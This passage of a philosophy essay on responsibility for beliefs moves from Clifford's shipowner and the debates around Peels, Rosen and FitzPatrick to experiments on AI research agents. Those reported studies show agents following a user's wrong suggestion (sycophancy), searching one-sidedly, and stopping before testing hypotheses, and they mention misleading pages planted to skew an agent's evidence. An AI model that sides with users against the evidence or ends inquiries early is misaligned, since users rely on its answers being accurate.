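The third condition excludes young children and people with severe Alzheimer's disease. The ferry agent, if it has beliefs at all, may well meet the second condition, because a search for weld failures could have changed its conclusion. It is much less clear that the agent has intellectual obligations.

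It is easy to be responsible for a belief in this sense, and being responsible doesn't imply being blameworthy. A shipowner who believes a good surveyor's report might have doubted it if he had also questioned the ship's carpenter. He is responsible for his belief, but he is blameless if he had no obligation to question the carpenter. He would be blameworthy only if he had violated an intellectual obligation relevant to the belief and had no excuse.

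Peels's critic Rossi pointed out that people influence many things for which they aren't responsible. Suppose a man neglects his job of filling an ambulance's oxygen bottles, and a patient dies. The patient's widow remarries, and her new husband abuses her children. The negligent man is partly to blame for the death but not for the abuse, though neither would have happened if he had filled the bottles. Peels concedes that his first two conditions were not enough. But he thinks being responsible for a belief takes much less than being responsible for such remote consequences, and he does not require that the person could have foreseen the belief.

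Rossi also accused the view of implying a kind of original sin. Suppose a woman still holds a belief only because she once neglected to check it, and years later a reliable friend assures her that it is true. Peels says that she seems to remain blameworthy, because she would not have the belief if she had met her obligation. That is rather harsh, since she now has a decent reason for it.

The same test is hard to reconcile with Clifford's view that the owner is exactly as guilty in the second ending, in which the ship arrives safely. If the ship was sound all along, an inspection would have confirmed the owner's belief, so he would have held it even if he had done his duty. Peels could instead blame the owner for believing too soon, since he would have suspended judgement until the surveyor came if he had merely taken his doubts seriously.

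### Whether the blame reaches the belief

Kalis and Schaubroeck (2018), in *Control over Our Beliefs?*, object that Peels has explained responsibility for acts, not for beliefs. In his example, a prime minister should have known about a fraud and could have ordered an investigation. They agree that her ability to order one is a reason to blame her for not doing so, but they don't see how it could be a reason to blame her for not knowing. Suppose she would have come across proof of the fraud by accident if she had ordered orange juice instead of coffee. Then she could have done something that would have changed her belief, but nobody would conclude from this that she should have known.

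Peels can account for the orange juice example because the prime minister had no obligation to order the juice. On his view, her influence over her belief might make her responsible for it, but not blameworthy. Still, the example shows that influence alone explains little, and that his account depends mostly on the obligation to investigate.

Peels answers the more general objection by saying that derivative responsibility is still responsibility. We blame people for explosions they caused, and for the burns of a one-year-old whom they left alone near a fire. This is a fair defence of the word "responsible". But an explosion is only something a person caused, whereas a belief is also part of how she sees things, and people who blame someone for a belief often blame her for seeing things that way. Kalis and Schaubroeck give the example of Holocaust deniers, whom we blame mainly for refusing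 to accept the evidence in front of them rather than for failing to look for evidence.

Kalis and Schaubroeck also dispute Peels's main argument against reasons-responsiveness, which concerned creatures who form beliefs properly but can't influence them. They agree that such creatures might not be responsible, but argue that this is because the creatures aren't responsive to reasons. The creatures react to inputs as thermostats do, without treating their reasons *as* reasons.

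It seems that people can go wrong in two ways, by mishandling the evidence they have or by mishandling the search for it. The denier does the first, the owner with the obedient clerks does the second, and Clifford's shipowner probably does both. Peels explains the second fault better than Hieronymi or McHugh does. But he has to trace the first to an earlier omission, such as a failure to become more open-minded, and people seem willing to blame the denier without knowing of one.

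### Norms of inquiry

Epistemologists have traditionally asked what a person should believe given her evidence. They have said less about which questions she should take up, how to pursue them and when to stop. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, calls the norms of inquiry *zetetic*, from a Greek verb meaning "seek for", and argues that they conflict with some familiar epistemic norms.

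Haziza's *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic* traces the conflict between norms of belief and norms of inquiry to the principle that a person ought to do what is necessary to resolve her inquiry. Suppose a surveyor is counting cracked planks while two sailors gossip beside him. By ordinary epistemic standards, he may believe whatever his evidence supports, and the gossip is excellent evidence about the captain's marriage. But if he starts drawing conclusions about the marriage, he will lose count, so the principle implies that he should not form beliefs that his evidence would fully justify.

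Friedman responds by giving up the familiar norms and holding that the only genuine epistemic norms are norms of inquiry. Haziza thinks philosophers can reconcile the two sets. Falbo (2023) resists the whole approach in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, arguing that norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical. *Inquiry and the epistemic* takes the middle position that some less traditional epistemic norms are norms of inquiry, but the traditional ones are not.

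Friedman's principle applies to people who are trying to answer a question, and the shipowner stopped trying, so he did not obviously violate it. To criticise him for stopping, we need a norm that required him to keep the question open.

### The duty to gather evidence

A duty to gather more evidence can't apply to everything because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doxastic voluntarism points out, nobody could carefully investigate every proposition that comes to mind. The entry suggests that the duty covers only a limited range of serious questions, and perhaps grows in proportion to their practical importance. For example, a person wondering about climate change should probably consult some evidence before settling on a view.

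Richard Feldman denies that people have an epistemic duty to look for more evidence. On his view, a person's epistemic duty at any moment is to have the attitude that fits the evidence she has then. If she is foolish or wicked not to look for more, her fault is prudential or moral. He also thinks she can have a duty to hold the fitting attitude without any control over her beliefs, because that duty belongs to her role as a believer.

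An advantage of his view is that it lets us say both that the owner with the obedient clerks believes what he should, given what he has seen, and that he should have seen more. If we treat these as a single judgment, we have to either call the owner's belief unjustified, although it fits all the evidence he has, or excuse the order he gave his clerks.

However, it is not always clear what evidence a person has. In another example from the same entry, someone learns that the sea may rise by 0.6 metres by 2100. Years ago, she learned that much of the island nation of Tuvalu lies lower than that, but she has never connected the two facts, so she doesn't realise that much of Tuvalu could be under water at high tide. If both facts count as evidence she has, Feldman's duty requires a belief she can reach only by thinking. The encyclopedia suggests that people are sometimes obliged to do that thinking.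 If so, even believing in line with one's present evidence can require some inquiry, though only in the form of thinking.

### What an inspection is worth

A calculation helps to separate the shipowner's possible faults. Suppose his evidence gives a 0.1 chance that his ship is unsound. Sailing an unsound ship results in a loss of 1,000, a crude figure that has to include the passengers' lives. Holding back a sound ship costs 60 in lost trade, and holding back an unsound one costs nothing. A perfect inspection costs 10.

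| Choice | Loss if unsound (chance 0.1) | Loss if sound (chance 0.9) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 60 | 54 |
| Inspect, then decide | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Inspecting is easily the best choice, even though the ship is probably sound. If the chance that she is unsound is *p*, the expected loss is 1,000*p* for sailing and 60(1 − *p*) for holding back. Inspecting is better than both whenever *p* is between 0.01 and about 0.83. The owner would need to be more than 99 per cent confident in his ship before it made sense to sail without inspecting her, so he can't defend himself by saying that he was 90 per cent sure.

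An inspection has this value only because it might change what the owner does. Suppose the surveyor never condemns a sound ship but misses one unsound ship in five, and the owner sails whenever the surveyor passes her. His expected loss is then 10 + (0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000) = 30, which is still better than holding back. If the surveyor passes every ship, the expected loss is 10 + 100 = 110, which is worse than sailing with no inspection. Looking only for favourable evidence is in effect the same as using a surveyor who passes every ship, because the result cannot change what the person does.

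Suppose two owners each send a ship out without inspecting it. The first believes there is a 0.1 chance that his ship is unsound. His confidence fits his evidence, so by Feldman's standard he has made no epistemic mistake. The second, who is more like Clifford's owner, talks himself into thinking the chance is only 0.005. By his own estimate, sailing has an expected loss of 5 and an inspection would cost 10, so skipping it seems sensible to him. Feldman can criticise the second owner's confidence, because the chance given his evidence is still 0.1.

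Skipping the inspection may not even have been imprudent. If insurance covers everything the owner would lose in a wreck, he saves 10 by sailing without an inspection and loses nothing if the ship sinks, so sailing is in his own interest. His failure is a moral one because his passengers bear most of the 1,000.

It is harder to say whether it is also an epistemic failure. Suppose the vessel were an empty raft whose loss would cost only 5. The expected loss from launching it would be 0.5, so nobody would pay 10 to inspect it. The evidence is as incomplete as before, but there is no longer a duty to inspect. This supports Falbo's view that such norms are practical.

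On the other hand, an inspection would make the owner's opinion more accurate even if nothing depended on it. One standard measure of inaccuracy is the square of the gap between a person's confidence in a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the owner's confidence that the ship is unsound is 0.1, his expected inaccuracy is (0.1 × 0.9²) + (0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.09. A perfect inspection would reduce it to 0, so he has some epistemic reason to inspect. But he has the same sort of reason to count the nails in the hull, and surely no duty to do that. The danger to the passengers seems to turn a weak epistemic reason into a duty. It is still a duty to find something out, which may be why it feels natural to say that he should have *known*.

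### Norms of attention

The owner could decide to send for a surveyor, but nobody can decide in the same way to notice something or to remember it at the right moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes duties of inquiry, which require people to do things to get information, from norms of awareness, which require them to be aware of certain things. Norms of awareness depend on moral norms, because people often can't meet their obligations to others without noticing what those obligations involve.

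The entry takes an example from George Sher. Alessandra drives to school on a hot day to collect her children and leaves the family dog in the van, as she usually does because the pick-up is quick. This time, she spends hours sorting out a confusing dispute about her children's behaviour, forgets the dog, and eventually finds it unconscious from the heat. She wished the dog no harm, and she did nothing wrong by leaving it for what should have been a few minutes. Many people would still blame her. Philosophers whom the entry calls *capacitarians* agree, because they think she was able to remember the dog, nothing serious enough to excuse her interfered, and she should have remembered.

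Remembering seems to happen to people rather than be under their control. George Sher accepts this and gives up the idea that responsibility requires control. Randolph Clarke treats norms of awareness as standards for judging whether a lapse is faulty, but denies that they create obligations. Samuel Murray argues that people have a capacity for vigilance that gives them direct control over how aware they are.

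Peels has a simpler answer, at least for some cases. Neil Levy had asked him how people can be responsible for ignoring a belief that nothing in the situation brings to mind. Peels replies that people can, and sometimes should, bring such beliefs to mind by taking care and paying attention. He allows excuses, such as serious illness or gunfire in the background. His answer doesn't help much with Alessandra, who had no reason to expect a long delay or set herself a reminder, but it helps more with a surveyor who lets his mind wander halfway along the hull.

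Unlike the surveyor, Clifford's shipowner had the worry come to him without any effort, and he turned his attention away from it. Turning away is much more like an act than forgetting is, so we can blame him for it without deciding whether people control what they notice.

### Benighting acts and tracing

By the time the ship sails, the owner sincerely believes it is sound, and sending out a sound ship is not wrong. People who blame him for sending it usually appeal to something he did or failed to do earlier. Philosophers call this *tracing*, which explains blame for a present state or act by an earlier culpable act or omission that led to it.

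*Tracing Culpable Ignorance* (Peels, 2011) describes an attack on three German ships in the Bay of Lübeck, ordered by the British air commander Sir Arthur Coningham on 3 May 1945. Coningham did not know that the ships held about 10,000 concentration camp survivors. An estimated 7,800 of them died. Whether he was partly to blame depends on whether his ignorance was culpable, and that seems to depend on whether he had failed to investigate carefully or to listen to people who knew more.

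In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith called such an earlier failure a *benighting act*, meaning an act or omission that leaves a person without a true belief she would have needed to see that her later conduct was wrong. The benighting act must itself be culpable. In one of Smith's cases, a doctor doesn't know about a side effect because her nurse accidentally threw away the medical journal supplement that described it. The doctor ought to have known about it, but she is not to blame for her ignorance.

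Smith also questioned how far the blame extends. *In Defense of Moderation* quotes her as saying that a culpably ignorant person can't be to blame for the later, unwitting act, because he doesn't meet one of the conditions of culpability. On that view, the owner is to blame for not inspecting the ship but not for sending it out. The paper defends the moderate view that he is also to blame, to some degree, for sending it out. Kalis and Schaubroeck's dispute with Peels is very similar, but it concerns a belief rather than an unwitting act.

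Manuel Vargas raised another problem for tracing. He argued that in many apparently straightforward cases, the person doesn't meet the epistemic condition on responsibility, which roughly requires her to have understood what she was doing and what might come of it. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, answers that a closer look at this condition makes the problem much less serious. Much depends on how specific her foresight must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vargas thinks she must foresee the particular kind of outcome that occurs, while John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only something more general. The more general requirement seems right for beliefs, because people rarely know in advance which mistake their carelessness will lead to. It is enough that the owner could see that, without an inspection, he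 might be wrong about the ship and people might get hurt, even if he didn't foresee a plank splitting in mid-ocean.

### Rosen's regress

If a benighting act must be culpable, something has to make it so. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, sketched a sceptical argument that starts from here, and he published a full version in 2004. Michael Zimmerman had published a similar argument in 1997. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets out Rosen's version in detail. In brief, it goes like this:

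1. A person is responsible for a wrong act either directly or because she is directly responsible for something earlier that led to it.
2. She is directly responsible for a wrong act only if she did it knowing that, all things considered, she should not.
3. If she acted from ignorance instead, she is responsible only if she was to blame for the ignorance.
4. She was to blame for it only if it came from an earlier failure to manage her opinions properly, and she was responsible for that failure.
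5. The same conditions apply to the earlier failure. Either she knew at the time that she ought to do better, or she was ignorant of that as well, and we have to look further back.
6. So she is responsible only if the act, or something in the chain of events behind it, was a knowing wrong.

The knowing wrong must be *clear-eyed akrasia*, which means acting against one's own judgement of what one should do while fully aware of that judgement. Rosen adds that we can never be confident that a particular act was akratic in this way, because minds are too opaque. He concludes that we should suspend judgement about blame. Zimmerman concludes instead that people are blameworthy much less often than we think.

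If the shipowner in Clifford's example knew he ought to send for a surveyor when he pushed his worry aside, he knowingly did wrong, and Rosen can allow that he is to blame. But if he sincerely thought an inspection unnecessary because the ship had always come home before, Rosen would ask how he came to think so, and might find years of complacency but no point at which he knowingly did wrong. On this view, an owner who had been complacent all his life could be blameless, while one who had an occasional pang of conscience would be to blame.

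### How the regress might end

FitzPatrick thinks Rosen exaggerates the difficulty of recognising akrasia. He gives the example of eating a third helping of ice cream in a week while knowing perfectly well that he shouldn't because of his cholesterol. People who act this way often feel guilty while they are doing it, and they would have little reason for guilt if they thought they were acting well. Their guilt is therefore evidence, though fallible, that they are acting against their own judgment.

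Peels argues that akrasia is also fairly common in conduct that affects what people believe. Students who know they should prepare for an exam often don't, and police officers often skip evidence they know they should collect. He thinks this is because the consequences are vague. A judge knows that the person he sentences will go to prison, but someone who skips a check doesn't know what mistake will follow, if any, so it is easier to give in to the temptation. This explanation fits the shipowner well, since he wanted to avoid an unpleasant inspection and didn't intend for anyone to drown.

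He also argues that if 95 per cent of culpable acts come from an earlier culpable act, rather than from akrasia, then a long chain of them probably includes an akratic act. The chance of going back two steps without reaching an akratic act is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and it falls below one half after 14 steps. However, this assumes that the acts in the chain are culpable, which Rosen doubts. A chain of ignorance can also end in an innocent mistake.

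Peels's most important reply is that a person can fall between akrasia and ignorance. Suppose he is babysitting a friend's four-year-old, and she tells him that the child is seriously allergic to milk. An hour later, he forgets and gives the child a glass of milk. He wasn't acting against a judgement he had in mind, but he wasn't ignorant either, since he still had the belief and could have recalled it. Zimmerman objects that a belief a person isn't thinking about can't be among her reasons for acting. Peels answers that a lecturer who tells students when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* does so partly because he believes there are students in the room, even if he isn't thinking about that.

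The shipowner may be in a similar position, since he might still have the doubt he stifled. Besides, if only conscious beliefs counted, people could escape blame just by refusing to think about what they were doing.

Another reply, from Alexander Guerrero, is that someone who admits that an act might be wrong can be blameworthy for doing it, even if she never concludes that it *is* wrong. The owner who thinks there is a one in ten chance that his ship is unsound knows enough to be cautious, so Rosen's search through the owner's past seems unnecessary.

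The second owner, who has brought his estimate down to 0.005, is a harder case. FitzPatrick's main argument concerns people like him, who are wrong but confident. He imagines Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his practices are perfectly acceptable. Potter has had a good education and has often heard his views challenged, but he dismisses the challenges as naive and, out of arrogance and complacency, never looks into them. FitzPatrick sets aside the case where Potter avoids criticism in order to keep an excuse, which Thomas Aquinas called *affected ignorance*, because Rosen could agree that this is culpable.

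FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to prevent or correct it, given her abilities and opportunities, but failed to do so through akrasia or by culpably indulging a vice such as laziness or dogmatism. She need not have known that she was doing wrong. Potter has plenty of opportunities to learn better and nothing prevents him from taking them, so his choice to dismiss his critics is culpable in itself, which stops the regress.

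Two objections to FitzPatrick's view have some force. Levy argues that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from their own point of view. Potter thinks his critics are fools, so from his point of view he has no reason to listen to them. Peels objects that the problem remains because FitzPatrick hasn't explained *why* we could reasonably have expected better. People can be indifferent to evidence because they were brainwashed or raised among others who were indifferent to it, and then they may not be to blame.

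FitzPatrick does offer an explanation, though. Potter knows from business that relying on a single group of analysts with an interest in the answer is dangerous, and he could have applied the same standard to his moral opinions. This gives him a reason of his own to listen, which partly meets Levy's demand, although Potter might sincerely see no similarity between morals and the stock market. FitzPatrick accepts that if Potter had no idea that people should examine their beliefs critically, we might have to look further into his past, as Rosen says.

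Other philosophers dismiss Rosen's requirement more quickly. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) argues that many people are blameworthy for acting wrongly even though they think their acts are permissible and have not mismanaged their moral beliefs. But this reply concerns ignorance of right and wrong, and the shipowner knew that it was wrong to drown people but was ignorant of the condition of his ship's planks.

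That makes the shipowner an easier case for FitzPatrick than Potter is. He only had to check his own ship as he would presumably have checked one that somebody was trying to sell him. That didn't require him to question his whole outlook, or to see a likeness between two very different parts of his life. An owner who had never learned, in any part of his life, that convenient opinions need checking would have a much better excuse.

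## AI systems that direct their own inquiries

People influence their beliefs mainly through what they search for, what they read and when they stop, and a research agent makes the same choices during a task. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue goals such as knowledge without sustained human input, and whose actions shape what others know. In a narrower sense, epistemic agency means reflecting on one's own beliefs and changing them. The paper sets this sense aside because scholars dispute whether AI systems have it and because an agent's effects on people matter for safety either way. But anyone who wants to blame an agent for a belief needs to know how much the agent controlled the inquiry that led to it.

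### The steps of an agent's inquiry

*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that exposes research agents to misleading evidence, includes a simple model of how they work. At each step, the agent has a history containing the question, its queries so far and the text they returned. Based on this history, the agent's policy either produces another query or stops. The search tool returns an ordered list of results for each query, usually with short extracts, which are added to the history. Once the agent stops, an answer rule turns the history into a conclusion. A budget limits the number of searches.

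The policy and the answer rule belong to the agent, and everything else comes from outside. Someone who plants misleading pages on the web changes the agent's history but not its policy. Two agents that search and reason identically could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the ferries.

The table divides the ferry agent's inquiry into finer steps.

| Step | What the model decides | What its user, developer or tools fix |
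|---|---|---|
| Question | What "fit for another season" means in practice | The user asks the question and may suggest an answer |
| Plan | Which smaller questions to pursue, such as welds, engines and past accidents | The developer's standing instructions may require certain steps |
| Query | The wording of each search | The search tool determines which documents match and how they rank |
| Selection | Which results to open | The tool supplies the titles and extracts that the model chooses from |
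| Weighing | How much each document counts, and whether to trust its source | Training gives the model its habits of judgement |
| Stopping | Whether it has read enough | The user or developer limits time, money or searches, and may force or block a stop |
| Report | What to conclude, and what to disclose about the search | The user or developer sets the length and format |

Training can also change when an AI system stops searching, as it did for the search agent described in *KARL* (2026). Its developers used reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the agent for good results. The agent seems to have learned a tendency to stop once further queries were adding little, rather than a fixed rule. This doesn't show that the decision to stop was really the developers', since teachers shape people's research habits too. But developers can also take the decision away from the model completely,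 for example by having the software around it end every search after five useless results.

### Reasoning well from a one-sided search

Suppose there are ten equally strong studies of the ferries, five favourable and five unfavourable. The agent starts with even odds that the ferries are safe. Each favourable study doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them, so reading all ten would leave the probability at 0.5. Instead, the agent searches for evidence that the ferries are safe, and finds four favourable studies and one unfavourable one. Four doublings and one halving bring the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89.

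Each of those five updates is correct if the sample is unbiased. Suppose two-thirds of studies come out favourable if the vessels are sound, and one-third if they aren't. A favourable study is then twice as likely if the vessels are sound, so it doubles the odds that they are. But the studies the agent finds will follow this pattern only if a study's result doesn't affect its chance of being found. Here the query found four of the five favourable studies but only one of the five unfavourable ones, so a favourable study was four times as likely to be found.

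An agent that knew this could correct for it. If the vessels are sound, favourable studies outnumber unfavourable ones by 2 to 1 in the literature, and the query raises this to 8 to 1 in the search results. If the vessels are unsound, unfavourable studies are twice as common in the literature, but the query still makes the results 2 to 1 favourable. A search result is therefore favourable 8/9 of the time if the vessels are sound and 2/3 of the time if they aren't, so finding a favourable study should multiply the odds that they are sound by only 4/3. A result is unfavourable 1/9 of the time if they are sound and 1/3 of the time if they aren't, so finding an unfavourable study should divide those odds by 3.

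| What the agent reads | Calculation | Odds that the vessels are sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Five studies, treated as an unbiased sample | 2⁴ × 1/2 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| The same five, corrected for the query | (4/3)⁴ × 1/3 | 1.05 to 1 | 0.51 |

The agent made the mistakes of searching in a one-sided way and then ignoring that it had. In practice it could hardly know that its query favoured one side by exactly four to one. But it wouldn't need to, because a second search, for evidence that the vessels are dangerous, might well have returned the other five studies.

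This example challenges the idea that a belief formed after a bad search can still fit the believer's evidence. A confidence of 0.89 fits the five studies, but the agent's history also contains the query, whose wording shows that the results are a slanted sample. So even Feldman, who thinks people's only epistemic duty is to believe what fits the evidence they have, could criticise the agent's confidence as well as its search. The same reasoning counts against the shipowner who forbade his clerks to bring him complaints. Unless he has forgotten the order, he has evidence that their silence doesn't indicate a lack of complaints.

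If the agent had instead used a neutral query and the search tool had ranked the favourable studies higher, the agent would still have ended up at 0.89, but nothing in its history would have revealed the slant. The agent would have made no mistake unless it had some other reason to suspect the tool.

### Following a user's suggestion

Experiments can show which step of a real agent's inquiry goes wrong. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 short documents. Because the worlds were fictional, models could not rely on facts remembered from training. In one experiment, each agent could search or open documents up to eight times in total. They compared each agent's performance on the same question with and without a remark in which the user named a wrong answer, admitted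 to being unsure, and asked the agent to check.

The remark lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by 42 percentage points. It also made the model's searches 41 points less likely to find any document supporting the right answer. In the 66 trials where Sol received the wrong suggestion but still opened such a document, it never adopted the suggestion. So Sol resembles the agent in the calculation, which handled its evidence well but had searched badly.

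Other models failed at other steps. Qwen3-Next's searches usually still found the opposing documents, but the model opened them much less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened one, but when it did, it still seemed to adopt the user's answer 45 per cent of the time. The grading may slightly overcount these cases, since it could treat a mention of the wrong answer as a choice. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on three of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 5.

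This may be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks, but the models may instead have trusted the user or shown sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The effects were smaller and less consistent when models stated their own hypothesis before searching. The search tool may also have contributed. It matched keywords, so a model that copied the suggested name into its query would get documents about that name, even if it had no preference for that answer. Clifford's shipowner turned away from the evidence because he wanted his ship to be sound, but a model could end up with equally one-sided evidence just by wording a query badly.

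Users' wording can also mislead models in more ordinary settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions accompanied by retrieved documents. The models answered correctly most often when the question presupposed the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presupposed something false.

Xiao and Yu also added a sentence to the agents' instructions telling them to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. This raised the accuracy of GLM-5, a model from Z.AI, by 30 points, although the model opened opposing documents barely more often. MiniMax opened them 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Reading opposing documents evidently helps only a model that can weigh the evidence in them.

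### Testing a hypothesis

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then tests 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and learn little. People whose first announced rule was right had made 1.79 tests that broke their current guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

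In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues gave eleven language models a similar task with a range of hidden rules and up to 45 tests. For every test that fit their current guess, the models made between 0.14 and 0.72 tests that went against it, so they searched more like the people who had failed at first. GPT-4o found the rule in 11 per cent of games and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73 per cent. Letting a model reason at length before each move usually made it more successful, but did not generally make it test against its own guess more often.

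Prompts that psychologists designed to make people consider opposites or alternatives also helped the models. The average success rate of models that reasoned before answering rose from 42 to 56 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Testing cases that fit one's guess isn't always a mistake, because such a case can refute the guess if the hidden rule is narrower.

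### First results and dead ends

The order of search results can affect even a model that resists a user's suggestion. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one supporting neither. Placing the document that supported the wrong answer above the one that supported the right answer made Claude Opus 5 adopt the wrong answer more often by 26 percentage points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 45.5, and MiniMax by 66.

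When the wrong document was ranked first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those trials. In the other 142, it gave the wrong answer 43 per cent of the time. It had only three actions, but that was enough to search once and open both documents. When Xiao and Yu gave the models all the evidence at the start, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten. That version was also easier in other ways, since reading didn't use up actions. Still, the result suggests that the search tool's ranking mattered mainly because it influenced what the models chose to read, including whether they looked further down the page.

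Agents also tend to persist with an approach that isn't working. Xiao and Yu gave agents a fabricated record of ten earlier steps along a false trail, or an equally long record of irrelevant searches, and checked whether they then adopted a strategy that could lead to the answer. Qwen3-Next always did so with no earlier record. It did so in 87 per cent of trials after the irrelevant searches, but in only 23.5 per cent after the false trail. Seven other models showed a weaker effect, with rates 4 to 17 points lower after the false trail than after the irrelevant searches.

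Psychologists call this sort of persistence in people the sunk-cost effect, and one explanation is that people feel personally responsible for a losing course and want to vindicate it. That doesn't seem to explain the agents' persistence, because describing the earlier work as another assistant's made no detectable difference to whether any of them changed strategy. They seem to have followed the record simply because it was in their context.

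### Stopping too soon and too late

The ferry agent stopped with most of its searches unused. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how often small search agents make this mistake. They examined more than 28,000 runs on question-answering tests and classed an agent's evidence as good if it was clear and sufficient for an answer. An untrained agent built on a seven-billion-parameter model answered without ever having good evidence in 63 per cent of runs. Agents trained by reinforcement learning did so in 35 per cent. The trained agents were right 32 per cent of the time when they answered from good evidence and 8 per cent when they answered without it.

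Much larger models can also stop early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max stopped after about 65 seconds. It had proposed a hypothesis and described what would refute it, but it tested nothing before reporting that it was ready for further instructions. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports using a separate program to prevent such stops. In one case, the agent tried to finish with a candidate whose score was too close to the baseline to be meaningful, and it kept searching only because the program overrode its decision.

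In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight actions to answer a question and, in some runs, replaced every search result with a paragraph about something else. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation, the agents called these results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but most of them kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, yet it answered only one of those questions then. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from what it already knew or had worked out.

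An agent that judges a result useless can still reasonably continue, since the next one might be better. So the researchers also asked agents how likely they were to succeed by answering now and by continuing. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering, but it answered at only 32 of them. It usually acted against its own assessment of what would work best, which is a practical analogue of the akrasia in Agolli's example. In McHugh's terms, the model recognised reasons to stop but rarely reacted to them.

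Telling the agents when to stop had only a partial effect. Small models that knew their budget waited until their last action to answer, and when the researchers doubled the budget, the models waited twice as long. The agents reliably stopped in line with their own judgements only when the surrounding software forced them to answer after five useless results. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent tested that partly did this without help. Llama-3.1-8B is small and several years old, so its failure to act on its own estimates may be weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

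### Two attempts at original research

These experiments use short questions with known answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a real inquiry. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to separate agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how far developers can control the personas of language models. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a further allowance for computing. Members of the original papers' teams then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

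The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

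Unlike Clifford's shipowner, the agents didn't favour convenient conclusions. They started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the results were bad, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Their mistake was to end their inquiries too soon, dropping claims after tests too small to show much.

The agents were also aware of the problems. Each could send its draft to a separate reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It pointed out that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied, and that failing with six signals did not show that no signal would work. The human reviewers considered these faults among the most serious. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing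 tool. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and had taken different approaches to the same questions in their own work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had a similar outcome. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper, and they ran the study before testing newer models such as Opus 5. Still, the agents received specific, accurate criticism of their inquiries while they had time and money left to act on it, and they mostly changed how they described their results.

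### How much of an inquiry AI systems govern

AI companies describe their systems as increasingly able to do research. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher and has already built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company means a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. OpenAI hopes to have the full researcher by March 2028.

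This is OpenAI's account of its own product. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the company's workload figure measures how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Kirgis and colleagues point out that in July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page document describing the models' capabilities and risks doesn't mention this. OpenAI is doing more than promoting its products, though. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that its chief scientist called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

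Even taken at face value, OpenAI's definition leaves people to choose the questions. eWeek describes the agents as taking on bounded pieces of work after people have decided what needs doing. In the table's terms, people control the question and often part of the plan, while the agent controls most of what happens between the first query and the report. This autonomy is narrow, but it covers the steps where the ferry agent went wrong. Clifford's shipowner didn't choose his question either, since he had to ask it because of the state of his ship.

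### Whether AI systems have fewer excuses than people

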